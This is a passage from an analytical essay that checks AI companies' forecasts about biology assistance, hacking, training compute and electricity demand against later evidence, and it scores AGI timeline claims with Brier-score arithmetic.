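The best outside evidence is less alarming. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little experience to do laboratory work with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed all the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. So few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and it tested models from mid-2025, the start of Amodei's window.

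Amodei's forecast was mainly about knowledge rather than practical skill, and the models' high test scores support him on that point. The trial suggests that practical skill was still a serious obstacle for beginners in 2025, and an official in 2023 could easily have understood his warning to mean that it would not be. Because developers added safeguards, the absence of an attack does not prove the forecast right or wrong.

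Anthropic's companion forecast about hacking came true early. In March 2025 the company expected dramatic advances in dangerous AI abilities, including cyberattacks, over the next two to four years. Its Mythos Preview model arrived 13 months later, with evidence of its hacking ability that outsiders could check.

### Power and computing

The numerical forecast in Anthropic's submission, that training one frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027, looks likely to be wrong. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

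A rough calculation shows how little power that requires. Suppose that each chip, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 2 kilowatts and does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. Five gigawatts would then run 2.5 million chips, which together do 2.5 × 10²¹ operations a second. The time they need to reach 10²⁶ is

10²⁶ / (2.5 × 10²¹) = 40,000 seconds

or about 11 hours. A company willing to wait 100 days could do the same training with roughly 23 megawatts, less than half a per cent of five gigawatts. Better or worse chips would change these figures by a few times, which is nowhere near enough to close the gap.

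The capability arrived with far less training compute than officials had been led to expect. Kaplan thinks better algorithms are the main reason and have driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year, whereas Amodei had told the Senate in 2023 that the figure was about two. At the sixfold rate, a training run that needed five gigawatts in March 2025 would have needed only about 0.2 gigawatts by December 2026.

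There are reasons not to dismiss the forecast. Kaplan said "most" models, so the strongest may have used more. Counting the operations used to train a finished model also leaves out the experiments and failed attempts behind it. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and 2027 has not begun. But a commenter on the LessWrong version of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expected training systems of only two gigawatts in 2028 and five by the end of 2030.

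Anthropic's 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 was a target it wanted the government to set, so it can't be scored as a prediction. It did reflect Anthropic's belief that the country would need tens of gigawatts more within three years, and supply has not kept up. All data centres worldwide used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, an average of 55 gigawatts, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge* (2026). The International Energy Agency expects 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, Asianet Newsable reported in November. That would add about 44 gigawatts of average AI demand worldwide in five years. Even with the spare capacity power plants need above the average, this is much slower than adding 50 gigawatts in one country in under three years.

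The projection Google passed on to the White House, of nearly 40 gigawatts more capacity for AI data centres worldwide between 2024 and 2026, also looks too high. Running constantly, that capacity would use about 350 terawatt-hours a year, almost three quarters of what all the world's data centres used in 2025.

The companies could fairly reply that they need power to run models as well as to train them. Udinmwen reports that some researchers at OpenAI were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. If AI does more and more work, demand for electricity could still reach the levels the companies predicted, though later and because of running models rather than training them, so an official who approved a power station in 2025 may not regret it. But an official who took the scarcity of five-gigawatt clusters as a sign that powerful AI was still far off would have been badly misled, because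 the models that settled famous problems in 2026 evidently didn't need clusters that large.

This also matters for export controls and for any law that applies to models based on how much computing was used to train them. If a company can advance the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold at that level would not cover most of the Claude models of 2026.

### Putting numbers on the words

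The Brier score, proposed by the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950, is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. Altman gave no probability for AGI by January 2029, but "confident" could reasonably mean 90 per cent. He would then score (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if he is right and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if he is wrong. A forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

The table applies the same arithmetic to other forecasts. Only Greenblatt stated his own number.

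| Forecast | Probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, "confident" of AGI by January 2029 | 90%, assumed | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Anthropic, "will be built" by January 2029 | 95%, assumed | 0.0025 | 0.90 |
| Anthropic, "expect" powerful AI by early 2027 | 50%, Greenblatt's guess | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Greenblatt, on the same event | 6% | 0.88 | 0.004 |
| Anthropic, powerful AI "could emerge" in late 2026 or 2027 | None | None | None |

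If powerful AI has not appeared by July 2027, Greenblatt will have done far better than Anthropic on that forecast, but Anthropic's score will be no worse than that of someone who guessed 50 per cent. Redwood Research argues in its essay that well-judged forecasts of 50 per cent fail half the time, so one failure shouldn't change anyone's opinion much. It also asks people who believed the forecast to admit the miss if it comes.

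The Brier score also punishes exaggeration. Suppose a company really believes that the chance of an event is *p* but tells officials it is *q*. The score it should expect is

(*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the penalty for stating a probability other than the one the forecaster believes, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The second depends only on how uncertain the event is. A company that believes 50 per cent and says 90 should expect a score of 0.41 instead of 0.25. But this penalty applies only if the company has given a number. A reader who takes Anthropic's "could" to mean 30 per cent would give it 0.49 if powerful AI arrives by the end of 2027 and 0.09 if it doesn't. A reader who takes it to mean 70 per cent would give it the reverse, and Anthropic could reject both readings.
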